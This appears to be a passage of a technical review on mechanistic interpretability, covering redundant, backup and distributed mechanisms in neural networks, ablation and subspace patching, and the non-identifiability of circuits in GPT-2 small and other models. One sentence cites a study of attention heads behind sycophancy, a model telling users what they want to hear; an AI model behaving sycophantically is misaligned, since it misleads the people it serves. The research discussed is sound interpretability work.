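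*On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) contains the objection that these tests rely on a situation in which Suzy doesn't throw and Billy misses anyway, although Billy is perfectly accurate in the model. Experiments on networks can have the same weakness. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the backup heads at their usual outputs, they essentially ran Halpern's test on a real network. This is a good way to find which route carried the signal, but it may put the network in a state that no prompt would produce.

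### Ablating the three tiny networks

The arithmetic for the three tiny networks is short. Let the input x be 1, and let ablation set a component to 0.

| Network | Output, intact | Output without A1 | Output without A2 | Output without both | A2 in the intact run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Backup | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 | ½ |

In Redundant, the output without A1 is min(1, 0 + 1) = 1. In Backup, A2 rises to 1 × (1 − 0) = 1 when A1 is removed, and the output is 0 + 1 = 1. The two networks give the same outputs in every column, so researchers who look only at the output can't tell them apart with any combination of these ablations. They can tell them apart by looking at A2 in the intact run. A2 is already active in Redundant, which makes it a case of overdetermination, but inactive in Backup, like Billy's rock that never hits, which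 makes it a case of preemption.

Researchers can also distinguish Backup from Redundant by cutting a connection instead of removing a component. Suppose they block only the signal from A1 to the output and leave A1 running. In Backup, A2 still receives A1 = 1 and stays at 0, so the output falls to 0. In Redundant, A2 already supplies a 1, so the output stays at 1.

Double ablations reveal that some kind of redundancy exists. In Redundant and Backup, each single ablation has an effect of 0, but the double ablation has an effect of 1. In Shared, each single ablation has an effect of ½, and the double ablation has an effect of 1, equal to their sum. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) treats effects that do not add up in this way as the signature of redundancy. The direction of the difference matters, because if a network needs both components, each single ablation has an effect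 of 1 and so does the double ablation, which makes the joint effect smaller than the sum.

### Missed causes in interpretability research

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability researchers have adopted the counterfactual view of causes without considering its known problems. Redundancy is common in trained networks, since researchers can prune much of a network with little loss in performance. Methods that ablate one component at a time therefore probably miss many causes, and nobody knows how many or what kind.

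Mueller's main example involves two neurons that both raise the activity of a third. Either one alone brings the third close to its maximum, so ablating just one has little effect. The two may still have different functions, such as one detecting geographical terms and the other political terms, while the third predicts country names. They would look interchangeable on a narrow set of prompts that all contain both kinds of term, and only more varied prompts would show the difference.

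He considers preemption easier to detect, because researchers can ablate the components they already know about and see which others begin to matter. Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers this way. The method requires finding the main component first, which would fail in Backup because A2 compensates completely. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that real backups tend to compensate only in part, so ablating an important component usually still has a visible effect. With overdetermination, researchers may find no component to start from.

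Mueller argues that networks may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, so a search that misses a few components in order to run fast enough could consistently hide the same kinds of feature. He also considers the objection that the rock-throwing puzzles concern events that either happen or don't, while effects in networks come in degrees. Degrees make partial causes easier to handle, but two components that push a third towards the same maximum still mask each other. Researchers also usually set a threshold for including a component in a circuit, which turns a matter of degree back into a yes-or-no decision.

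### Dependence that breaks along a chain

Mueller's other problem, which concerns the arrows in a circuit diagram, is that counterfactual dependence is not transitive. C can depend on B, and B on A, without C depending on A. For example, a hiker sees a boulder rolling towards them, ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have lived if there had been no boulder. Lewis made causation transitive by definition, so his theory would count the boulder as a cause of the survival. Halpern and Pearl's definition does not make causation transitive.

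Networks can have the same structure. In McGrath and colleagues' erasure example, a later component subtracts whatever an earlier one writes. The later component depends on the earlier one, and the output depends on the later one, but the output is 0 whatever the earlier one does. If a diagram had arrows from the earlier component to the later one and from the later one to the output, each arrow would be correct, but together they would wrongly suggest that the earlier component affects the output.

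Dependence does carry along the chain from A to B to C if A can put B into every state B can take and every path from A to C passes through B. Mueller thinks networks will rarely meet these conditions at the level of neurons or heads, because many neurons influence B at once and there are usually many paths from A to C that bypass B.

Researchers then have to decide whether to keep a component that affects other components but has little measurable effect on the output. Mueller reanalysed a circuit that continues numbered lists in Pythia-70M, a small language model. Its nodes were features, patterns of activity that a separate tool had extracted from the model. One feature in layer 3 promoted the next number in a sequence, but no arrow led into it, so the circuit didn't show where its information came from. When Mueller traced what affected that feature, rather than what affected the final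 output, he found earlier features that detected particular numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing sequences. He also found features that responded to numbers inside citations, which may have reflected the test prompts more than the general mechanism. Keeping every effect of one component on another would soon make a circuit too large to read.

He recommends reading each arrow as a claim about only two neighbouring components, and keeping at least some components that matter locally. Researchers should vary their prompts and use separate test data that differ from those prompts in controlled ways. They should also test in both directions, by ablating active components and injecting high activations into inactive ones. Injection would find A2 in Backup, because forcing A2 to 1 when x = 0 changes the output from 0 to 1. The drawback is that injection shows what a component could do,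 even if the component never does it on a normal input.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen and colleagues address part of this problem with a method that sorts connections into AND, OR and ADDER gates. The receiving component needs all its inputs in an AND gate, needs only one in an OR gate, and adds its inputs together in an ADDER gate. Their toy OR gate computes 1 − max(0, 1 − (A1 + A2)), which is the Redundant network written differently.

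With two inputs, noising one and denoising one both leave one input clean and the other corrupted. The procedures detect different gates because noising compares this state with a run in which both inputs were clean, while denoising compares it with a run in which both were corrupted.

| Gate | Receiver, both inputs clean | Receiver, one of each | Receiver, both corrupted | Noising one input | Denoising one input |
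|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | large change | no change |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | no change | large change |
| ADDER | 1 | ½ | 0 | change | change |

Chen and colleagues therefore search for a circuit twice, once with each procedure. They label connections that only noising finds as AND, those that only denoising finds as OR, and those that both find as ADDER. The labels are reliable only if the two circuits are about the same size, because otherwise the larger one contains ADDER connections that the smaller one leaves out. Other kinds of gate may exist, such as one that responds when exactly one input is active, and this method cannot identify them.

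Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as OR gates, but the comparison is limited because denoising finds redundant routes only if they are already active. Denoising copies a component's clean activation. In Backup, A2's clean activation is 0, so copying it changes nothing, and neither procedure would detect A2's connection to the output.

How much of an OR gate survives an ordinary search, which relies on noising, depends on the search method:

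- **ACDC** tries removing connections one by one and makes a removal permanent if the output hardly changes. It discards the first input of an OR gate and then finds that the second has become essential, so the order of the search decides which one appears in the circuit.
- **EdgePruning** learns which connections to keep. It also keeps one, because a second would make the circuit larger without improving its output.
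- **EAP** uses gradients to estimate the effect of each connection while all the others remain intact. It finds neither.

These omissions follow from the searches' goals. Chen and colleagues argue that the smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness, meaning it reproduces the model's output when run alone, includes every AND and ADDER connection but only one from each OR gate. The smallest complete circuit, meaning one whose removal does the most damage to the model's performance, includes every OR and ADDER connection but only one from each AND gate, because cutting one input disables an AND gate, while an OR gate works until every input is cut. The argument assumes that each receiver feeds the output directly. In a circuit with several layers, cutting the last few connections could do just as much damage.

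Selecting circuits for being both small and faithful favors those that leave out redundant routes. The resulting circuit can accurately describe one sufficient route, but it does not show that the rest of the network is uninvolved.

### Gates in GPT-2 small

Chen and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2 small on the IOI task. To check the labels, they cut one or both of two connections into the same receiver. The table gives the receiver's remaining effect on the model's output, measured by KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

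| Gate | Both connections kept | One cut | Both cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.50 | 0.02 or 0.04 | 0 |
| OR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0 |
| ADDER | 0.65 | 0.32 or 0.36 | 0 |

The OR row has almost the same pattern as Redundant, and the ADDER row has almost the same pattern as Shared. Some of this agreement follows from how the labels are assigned, because a connection is labeled OR partly for having little effect under noising.

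The gates also fit the heads' functions to some extent. An AND gate usually takes inputs from heads with different functions. For example, duplicate token heads and previous token heads together feed an induction head, which continues repeated sequences. An OR gate nearly always takes inputs from heads with the same function, as when several induction heads feed one S-inhibition head.

It is harder to tell how common each gate is. In circuits of about 5,000 connections, OR connections made up about 41% of the total with ACDC, 21% with EAP and 18% with EdgePruning. The share of ADDER connections rose from about 30% with ACDC to 57% with EdgePruning. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to EAP and EdgePruning favouring connections with large individual effects, which OR connections lack. The percentages therefore reflect the search method as much as GPT-2 small. ADDER gates contributed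 the most to the output with all three methods.

### Does overdetermination occur in real models?

In 2024, Mueller acknowledged that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Researchers had found preemption, in the form of backup heads and the Hydra effect. But when several components supported the same output, their effects usually added up, so ablating any one of them made a measurable difference.

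Later evidence partly supports him. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) covers models answering questions about images that conflict with what the models learned in training. In Qwen-VL 7B, 21 heads favoured the learned answer. Ablating them all changed the model's answer on many examples, and on 85.5% of those examples, ablating any single head did not. But each head the researchers tested individually contributed part of the learned answer's margin, and ablating it lowered that margin by between 0.2 and 1.7 points. The heads looked redundant only because the measure was whether the answer changed. The Shared network would also look redundant if any output of ½ or more counted as a success.

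The OR connections in GPT-2 small are better evidence for overdetermination. Chen and colleagues describe them as linking backup paths, but the researchers cut connections and left the sending components running, so a dormant backup that responds to the main component's activity would not have been triggered. If the receiver kept working anyway, the other input was probably already strong enough, which suggests real overdetermination, at least for single connections in a small model.

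Ablating whole heads gives less certain results. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) jointly ablates pairs of heads involved in sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and identifies three heads that can substitute for one another. As with Redundant and Backup, substitution alone doesn't show whether all three were active before the ablation.

### The cost of testing every combination

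In principle, researchers could find every redundant route by ablating every possible set of components. A network with N components has 2ᴺ sets. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which gives about 2 × 10⁴³ sets, before counting MLP blocks or individual connections. Testing all pairs of heads takes only 10,296 ablations, but it would miss redundancy among three heads that can each do the job alone. Testing all triples takes another 487,344. More efficient searches do not remove the difficulty entirely. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) does not require circuits to be minimal, because earlier work had shown that finding minimal circuits is intractable.

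Methods that need less computation test only some of the combinations. Mueller suggests greedy search, which builds up a set one component at a time. Chen and colleagues combine noising and denoising, which takes at most twice as much computation as an ordinary search but can miss dormant backups.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a method that divides a model's weights into small pieces and rates how important each piece is for a given input. Its check on these ratings is stricter than removing all the unimportant pieces at once, because every subset that contains the important pieces should reproduce the model's output. There are too many subsets to test, so the method weakens the unimportant pieces by random amounts and also searches for the combination of amounts that changes the output most. In Redundant, a check like this would reject the conclusion that neither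 component matters, because removing both sets the output to 0. It would accept either A1 or A2 as the only important component.

All these methods assume that the researcher has chosen suitable parts to remove. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a language model with logic-based units, where ablating one readable unit changed the next-token predictions negligibly. Training had spread the same feature over many units, so the paper recommends removing the feature from all of them at once instead of searching for the right set.

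## Distributed representations: one variable spread over many components

Ablating a component can also have almost no effect because the component held only a small part of the information. Suppose 100 neurons each supply 1% of a variable's value. Ablating one lowers the value by 1%, which is easy to mistake for no effect, but ablating 50 halves it. If the neurons were copies and a single copy was enough, ablating 99 of them would not change the variable.

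The 100 shares are a distributed representation, as in the Shared network, so an explanation that names one share leaves out 99% of what produces the output. An explanation that names one of the 100 copies does describe a route that is enough to produce the output, because the copies are redundant, as in the Redundant network.

### Superposition and directions

Neurons in language models rarely represent just one feature, meaning one recognisable property of the input. Many respond to several unrelated features, which makes neurons an inconvenient unit of explanation. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains this with the superposition hypothesis, that a network represents more features than it has neurons.

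A layer can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron. Activation space has one axis per neuron, so a direction is a fixed set of proportions across neurons. If features with strengths x₁, x₂ and so on have directions W₁, W₂ and so on, the layer's activations are x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …. A space with n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to one another, but many more that are nearly at right angles. Because nearly perpendicular directions overlap slightly, features interfere with one another, and one active feature looks like faint activity in others.

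A single neuron can hold two features as h = x₁ − x₂, and a later layer can recover them as max(0, h) and max(0, −h). If x₁ is 0.7 and x₂ is 0, the later layer correctly recovers 0.7 and 0. If both are 0.7, h is 0 and both features are lost. The scheme works as long as the two are rarely active together. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress features into fewer dimensions and recover them. When the features were usually active, the networks kept the most important ones and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, the networks stored more of them than they had dimensions, at first in opposite pairs like this one. This is called superposition. Because the data were synthetic, the experiment shows that superposition can occur but not how common it is in language models.

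Superposition is a reason to study directions instead of neurons. Suppose a feature of strength x has the direction (0.6, 0.8) across two neurons, which then have activations 0.6x and 0.8x. Projecting the activations onto this direction gives 0.6 × 0.6x + 0.8 × 0.8x = x. Ablating the first neuron reduces the result to 0.64x and may also damage every other feature that uses that neuron. Changing the activations only along the direction alters this feature without affecting anything at right angles to it.

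However, directions can hide redundancy. The activations (A1, A2) are (x/2, x/2) in Shared and (x, x) in Redundant. Both lie on the same diagonal, and moving the activations along it controls the output in both networks, so a researcher who studies only that direction won't learn whether one component would have been enough.

Neurons can also be a useful unit of explanation. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the directions found by sparse autoencoders, which learn features from a model's activations. On a test of subject–verb agreement, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour.

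### Every subset of twelve neurons

Removing a group of neurons can change a model's answer without showing what each neuron contributes. In a 2026 example from the interpretability company Goodfire, the open language model Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". After Goodfire removed 18 neurons linked to the film, the model answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left that probability at 0.91.

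In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how much of such a group is necessary. Qwen3-32B was too large for the available hardware, so the experiments used models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters and groups of 12 neurons. A group of 12 has only 4,096 subsets, and Yavuz tested all of them.

In the first study, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities by choosing between two options, such as Paris and Stockholm. Setting the 12 selected neurons to zero lowered the logit difference by 27%, while zeroing random neurons hardly changed it. The neurons' effects were almost perfectly additive, and the group had a similar effect on new questions. When Yavuz instead replaced their activations with values from other capital questions, the logit difference stayed almost the same, because the activations barely varied between questions (a typical size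 of 2.53 and a typical deviation of 0.12). The model depended on a nearly constant signal from these neurons. The zeroing results alone looked like good evidence that the neurons help recall capitals, but the tests gave no evidence that they carried information about Paris in particular.

The second study used questions with an intermediate step. To say who killed the father of *The Lion King*'s main character, a model has to get from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Yavuz also asked the model who the main character is, copied the activations of 12 neurons from that run into the two-step run, and checked whether the model preferred "Simba" to "Scar". Copying activations from random neurons never flipped the answer in any of the three models tested.

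| Model | Questions tested | Flipped by all 12 neurons | Smallest subset that flips the answer | Flipped questions with two disjoint subsets that each flip the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 1 to 6 neurons | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 1 to 8 neurons | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 1 to 7 neurons | 7 of 8 |

Each neuron mostly contributed part of the total effect. The sum of the neurons' individual effects, scaled down by about a fifth, accounted for 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets. Two subsets that each flip the answer still look like redundant causes when they have no neuron in common.

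Shares can look like substitutes when the outcome is yes or no, as with the 21 heads in Qwen-VL 7B. Suppose patching any of the 12 neurons lowers the logit difference by 0.6. If the difference starts at 3, patching any six neurons lowers it by 3.6 and flips the answer, and so does patching the other six. If it starts at 5, flipping the answer takes nine neurons, and any two sets of nine overlap. Each neuron has the same effect in both cases, and only the initial logit difference changes.

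The results fit this pattern. The full group flipped the answer to 28 questions. Disjoint subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions with an initial logit difference below 4, but for only 4 of the other 13. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data, and so treats this comparison as exploratory.

This is a small study by a single author, and every subset came from 12 neurons chosen in advance. Yavuz identified the disjoint subsets by their logit differences without checking what text the models would generate. Part of the effect was also simple disruption, since copying in activations from an unrelated two-step question typically removed 85% to 92% of the logit difference. This weakens the claim that the neurons stand for "Simba" specifically.

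### Several partial mechanisms at once

Components that share a task may each do something different. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) reports this in Pythia-2.8B when it completes prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". Some attention heads attend to the subject and promote facts about the Colosseum, such as "Rome" and "Italy". Others attend to the relation and promote many countries, including "Italy" and "Spain". A third group does both, and the MLP blocks also promote countries in general. The model outputs "Italy" because all of these components promote it.

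They call a computation additive if several components independently raise the right answer's logit in different ways, and together favour the right answer even where one alone would not. Their toy example tests whether a number is divisible by 6. One component adds 1 to the score for "true" if the number is divisible by 2, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. The score for 12 is 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the answer is "true". The score for 4 is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the answer is "false". Removing either component would make the answer for 12 wrong. The Shared network is not additive in this sense, because its two components do the same thing.

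The separate contributions are easiest to see when one of them doesn't fit the question. Heads that read the subject still promote "basketball" when the prompt asks which country Michael Jordan is from. When Chughtai and colleagues patched the main relation-reading heads, performance did not fall on average, which suggests those heads attend little to the subject. The dataset was small and handwritten, and an answer counted as correct if it was among the model's top ten answers.

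Arithmetic appears to involve many more partial mechanisms. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied mainly Llama3-8B on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the model's 16 middle and late layers were enough to produce correct answers. One of these neurons is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it promotes numbers in that range. The researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons to simple rules like this and called the collection a "bag of heuristics".

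Such rules could together determine an answer. Suppose one promotes results from 150 to 180, another promotes results from 130 to 160, and a third promotes results ending in 8. Many numbers satisfy one or two of these rules, but only 158 satisfies all three.

Removing every neuron of one type lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 points on problems to which that type's rule applied. Other rules still supported the right answer. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer that matched the problem at hand brought accuracy close to zero. Nikankin and colleagues also found that problems Llama3-8B got wrong had more matching neurons than problems it got right, but the neurons' combined support for the correct answer was slightly weaker.

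*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes parallel paths for addition. One includes a feature that is active when the two numbers end in 6 and 9 and promotes answers ending in 5, while another estimates the size of the sum. The tracing method, described in *Circuit Tracing*, replaces the model's MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder, so the paths it finds may not be the ones the original model uses.

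Later studies found more order in these collections of rules:

- Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix. They propose that the models add by combining the helices of two numbers into the helix of their sum.
- *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that heuristic neurons in Llama 3 8B tend to match particular digits. For example, a neuron for results from 900 to 999 belongs to a circuit for the hundreds digit. The neurons may therefore be parts of a digit-by-digit procedure, though the evidence is a small qualitative study.
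- Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a group of neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B that computes several remainders in parallel. For 6 + 8, these include 0 for division by 2, 4 for division by 5 and 4 for division by 10. The model uses the same neurons to work out which month comes six months after August.

Goodfire could change which month the model named by altering these remainders, but only after making the signals many times stronger than normal. It is therefore unclear how much the neurons affect the answer in ordinary use.

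*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) presents algorithms and heuristics as opposing explanations, and *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) still builds on the heuristic one. The two explanations may be compatible. A neuron that is active for even results is a heuristic when studied alone, but it could also be the part of a larger algorithm that tracks the remainder after division by 2. An explanation that lists the heuristics could be accurate about every neuron and still miss how the neurons work together.

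### Patching a direction

Ordinary activation patching replaces everything a component outputs. To change one distributed variable and leave the rest alone, researchers can patch a single direction, or several at once, which is called subspace patching. Let a be the component's activations in the run they want to change, a* its activations in another run, and v a direction of length 1. The patched activations are

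a′ = a + (v·a* − v·a)v

Here v·a measures how far a extends along v. The patch replaces that value with the one from the other run and leaves the part of a perpendicular to v unchanged.

Finding v is the difficult part. In 2023, Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns v by gradient descent. The researcher proposes a simple causal model with a variable such as "which name came first", and DAS adjusts v until patching along it changes the network's output as the simple model predicts. DAS can find a variable that no single neuron carries. Méloux and colleagues point out that the usual score for such matches assumes that different variables occupy separate activations, which may not be true of real networks.

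### Can a patch switch on a dormant pathway?

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that a patch can have the predicted effect even if the network never uses the patched direction. Their toy network has an input x, three hidden units and an output y:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

Only h₃ carries the input to the output. The unit h₁ copies the input but is disconnected from the output. The unit h₂ is dormant, much like A2 in the Backup network. It stays at 0 on every input but would change the output if something activated it.

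Now let x be 1, so the hidden units are (1, 0, 1), and patch in the value from a run where x is 5, along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The patch splits the difference of 4 in h₁ equally between the two units, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as when x is 5. But h₃ still has its old value, so the whole change in the output came through h₂. No input could produce this state, because h₂ is always 0 without the patch.

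Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. Which of the two names the name movers attend to depends partly on whether the repeated name came first or second. The researchers used DAS to look for this position signal in the layer 8 MLP block and in the residual stream just after it. Wang and colleagues had found that this MLP block contributes little to the task. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference. A reduction of more than 100% means that, on average, the wrong name's logit was higher than the correct name's.

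| What the patch replaced | Reduction in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP block | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

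The disconnected part exists because the MLP block has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity cannot affect the output. The residual stream has no such dimensions, so the researchers instead removed the part of its direction that the name movers do not read. The direction in the MLP block depended heavily on its disconnected part, while the direction in the residual stream did not.

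Alternatively, the MLP block might carry the position signal in two ways that normally cancel out, so that patching one direction disturbs the balance. Makelov and colleagues admit that they have no definition of the true explanation that would rule this out. They think it is unlikely because they could still find an effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. They also argue that such directions should exist in almost any MLP block between two communicating components, and it would be surprising if all those blocks took part in the task.

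In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, reject the word "illusion" and regard these directions as facts about how the network represents information. They also argue that the test for an illusion would reject even h₃. Part of the h₃ direction is disconnected, because raising h₃ by 2 and lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a patch along this remainder moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

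This counterexample uses the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2), which is shorter than 1, but the formula for patching requires a direction of length 1. After rescaling, the patch moves the output all the way to 5, so h₃ passes the test. This contradicts the reply's claim that rescaling would make the problem worse. The misleading direction also passes, because (0, 2, 1) is the only direction in this network that affects the output, and both candidates reduce to it. The toy network therefore shows that the test can miss a dormant pathway, but it doesn't show that the test rejects a genuine one.

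Other objections in the reply are stronger. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that three components that each remove half of the logit difference would together flip the answer. They are right that a component can contribute part of an effect without flipping the answer alone, but this does not show that the intact model uses this direction.

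Makelov and colleagues also used DAS to make GPT2-XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris, and the effect again depended on a disconnected part. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained on a single pair of facts, so it may only insert the desired answer and may not work for any other fact.

The evidence from GPT-2 small still supports the main warning. Patching the whole MLP block did not weaken the model's preference for the right name, and random weights produced a similar direction. The success of the patch is therefore poor evidence that the block normally carries the position signal. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for the direction in the residual stream, which carries all information passed between layers at a given position, and then checking which components write to it and read from it.

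The two groups agree that the position signal is in the residual stream after layer 8, and Wu and colleagues then asked which attention heads put it there. Wang and colleagues had identified heads 6 and 10 of that layer as S-inhibition heads. Patching a direction in any single head of the layer flipped no answers, patching one across heads 6 and 10 together flipped fewer than 20%, and patching one across the layer's whole attention output flipped about 48%. Single heads may still carry part of the signal, because this score counts only changed answers. Leaving out head 6 or head 10 lowered the score most, so the original circuit includes the layer's two largest contributors, but an explanation of how the model represents name position has to include the smaller contributions too.

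## Many subnetworks that pass the same tests

A circuit that passes its tests may be one of many that would pass, and researchers who stop at the first one won't know whether there are others. This problem is called non-identifiability, a term from statistics, and it means that the accepted tests do not single out one of several incompatible explanations. For example, someone who knows only that two numbers add up to 10 can't work out what they are, however precisely they measure the total. The Redundant network has the same problem, because "A1 computes y" and "A2 computes y" both reproduce every output.

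Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they explain the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. A rough summary and a detailed account of the same mechanism are therefore compatible.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

To see how many explanations can pass the same tests, Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could test every possible circuit.

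They ran each circuit with all other neurons and connections removed, and 85 gave the right answer every time. They then looked for ways to label the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that fitted the neurons' activations. They found 535.8 labelings per circuit on average, or about 45,500 in total. They also started from candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that carry them out. With only two candidates, they found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

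Some of these explanations differ less than one might expect from the totals. In a similar network, one neuron (P) is on unless both inputs are 1, and another (Q) is on only if both inputs are 0. A neuron in the next layer can be labelled either "P" or "P or Q". The two labels agree on every input because Q is never on without P. They would disagree only if someone switched Q on by itself. Other labels depend on the threshold the researcher sets between "off" and "on". With a higher threshold, the same neuron computes "P but not Q". The problem remains, though, because the 159 mappings passed tests that intervene on the neurons.

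As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that started with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one labelled circuit.

Training a network on several tasks had the opposite effect. Among networks with hidden layers of three neurons, those that had to compute more logic gates at once had fewer explanations for each gate, at least up to four gates. A language model is far larger than these networks but also does far more, so the two effects oppose each other, and experiments this small can't show which is stronger.

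### Two circuits with few shared connections

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 small. (They are a different group from the Chen and colleagues who sorted connections into gates.) Their circuits have to work alone while every connection outside them carries zeros. The search learns which of the model's roughly 32,000 connections to keep by minimising

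loss = fidelity + λₛ × sparsity + λ_c × completeness + λₒ × overlap

The four terms penalise wrong answers, large circuits, any remaining ability of the rest of the model to do the task, and the reuse of connections from an earlier circuit. Each λ sets the weight of its term.

On the IOI task, the search found circuit A, with 1,158 connections, and circuit B, with 1,289. Both ranked the right name higher on every prompt. They share 96 connections, or 4.1% of the 2,351 that appear in either. Two random selections of the same sizes would share about 46. On eight other tasks, involving grammar or computer code, two circuits overlapped by 5% to 11%.

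These figures depend on the search and on what counts as overlap. When the search did not penalize overlap, two IOI circuits shared 18.5% of their connections. Circuits A and B largely connect the same components in different ways. They share 64.2% of their components, but chance alone would give about 54%, because each circuit uses about 70% of the model's components.

Chen and colleagues then ran the search 20 times. The circuits averaged 99.6% accuracy, but only 11 connections appeared in all of them. The researchers conclude that the model has no common core for this task. They also argue that the alternatives are active in normal operation, unlike the backups in the Hydra effect, which respond to an ablation.

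Their own results make both conclusions doubtful. When the 11 shared connections ran alone, they still selected the right name more than 90% of the time, so they look like a small common core. The overlap percentage doesn't reveal this core because it counts every connection equally, including the hundreds that add only the last few points of accuracy.

The removal tests don't fit two independent routes either. Removing A leaves about 93% of B's connections in place, so B should still be able to do the task fairly well. But accuracy fell to 46.2% when A was removed and 45.8% when B was removed, both slightly worse than guessing between the two names. So although each circuit can do the task alone, neither makes up for the other's removal from the full model. In the Redundant network, by contrast, removing either component leaves the output intact.

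### The subset-sum argument

Chen and colleagues use a counting argument to explain why there are so many circuits. Suppose that each connection adds a fixed amount to the logits, regardless of which other connections are present. The effect of a circuit is then the sum of its connections' contributions, and there are many more circuits than distinguishable sums. For example, if 20 connections each contribute a whole number from 0 to 100, there are 184,756 ways to choose ten of them but only 1,001 possible totals, so at least 185 choices must give the same total.

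The general version considers circuits with s connections out of E and compares them on D numbers, one for each relevant logit on each prompt. Let B be the most that any connection can change any of these numbers, and let δ be the largest difference that counts as negligible. The sums then fall into at most

K = (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)ᴰ

cells, where the brackets mean rounding up. If the number of possible circuits is greater than K, at least two circuits must land in the same cell and have nearly the same effect. If it is greater by a wide enough margin, some pair in the same cell must also have little overlap.

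The proof uses the model's margin to get from similar effects to right answers. If the model's top answer leads by at least γ and each of a circuit's logits differs from the full model's by less than γ/2, the circuit gives the same answer as the model. But two circuits in the same cell are only guaranteed to be close to each other, so both could be far from the full model and wrong on every prompt. This step requires the circuits to be close to the full model, which Chen and colleagues assume.

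The guarantee also weakens quickly as the test gets longer, because K grows exponentially with D. The proof uses a simplified graph with one connection for each head and MLP block, or 156 connections for GPT-2 small. If δ is as large as B, the count guarantees a match on only about 20 numbers, such as the logit difference on each of 20 prompts.

The argument makes it plausible that large networks contain many interchangeable circuits, but the evidence that GPT-2 small has them for IOI comes from the searches. The argument also applies to any large collection of numbers, including the contributions in an untrained network, so it gives no reason to think that the model runs several mechanisms at once.

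### Three connections in a chain

Chen and colleagues next searched the 11 shared connections for the smallest set that could still do the task. They found three, which form a single chain:

input → first MLP block → head 10.7 → output

Head 10.7 is head 7 of layer 10, counting from zero. The chain by itself chose the right name on 86.7% of prompts. The researchers then removed these connections from the otherwise intact model.

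| Connections removed from the full model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Input → first MLP block | 99.9% |
| First MLP block → head 10.7 | 99.9% |
| Head 10.7 → output | 99.8% |
| Any two of the three | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

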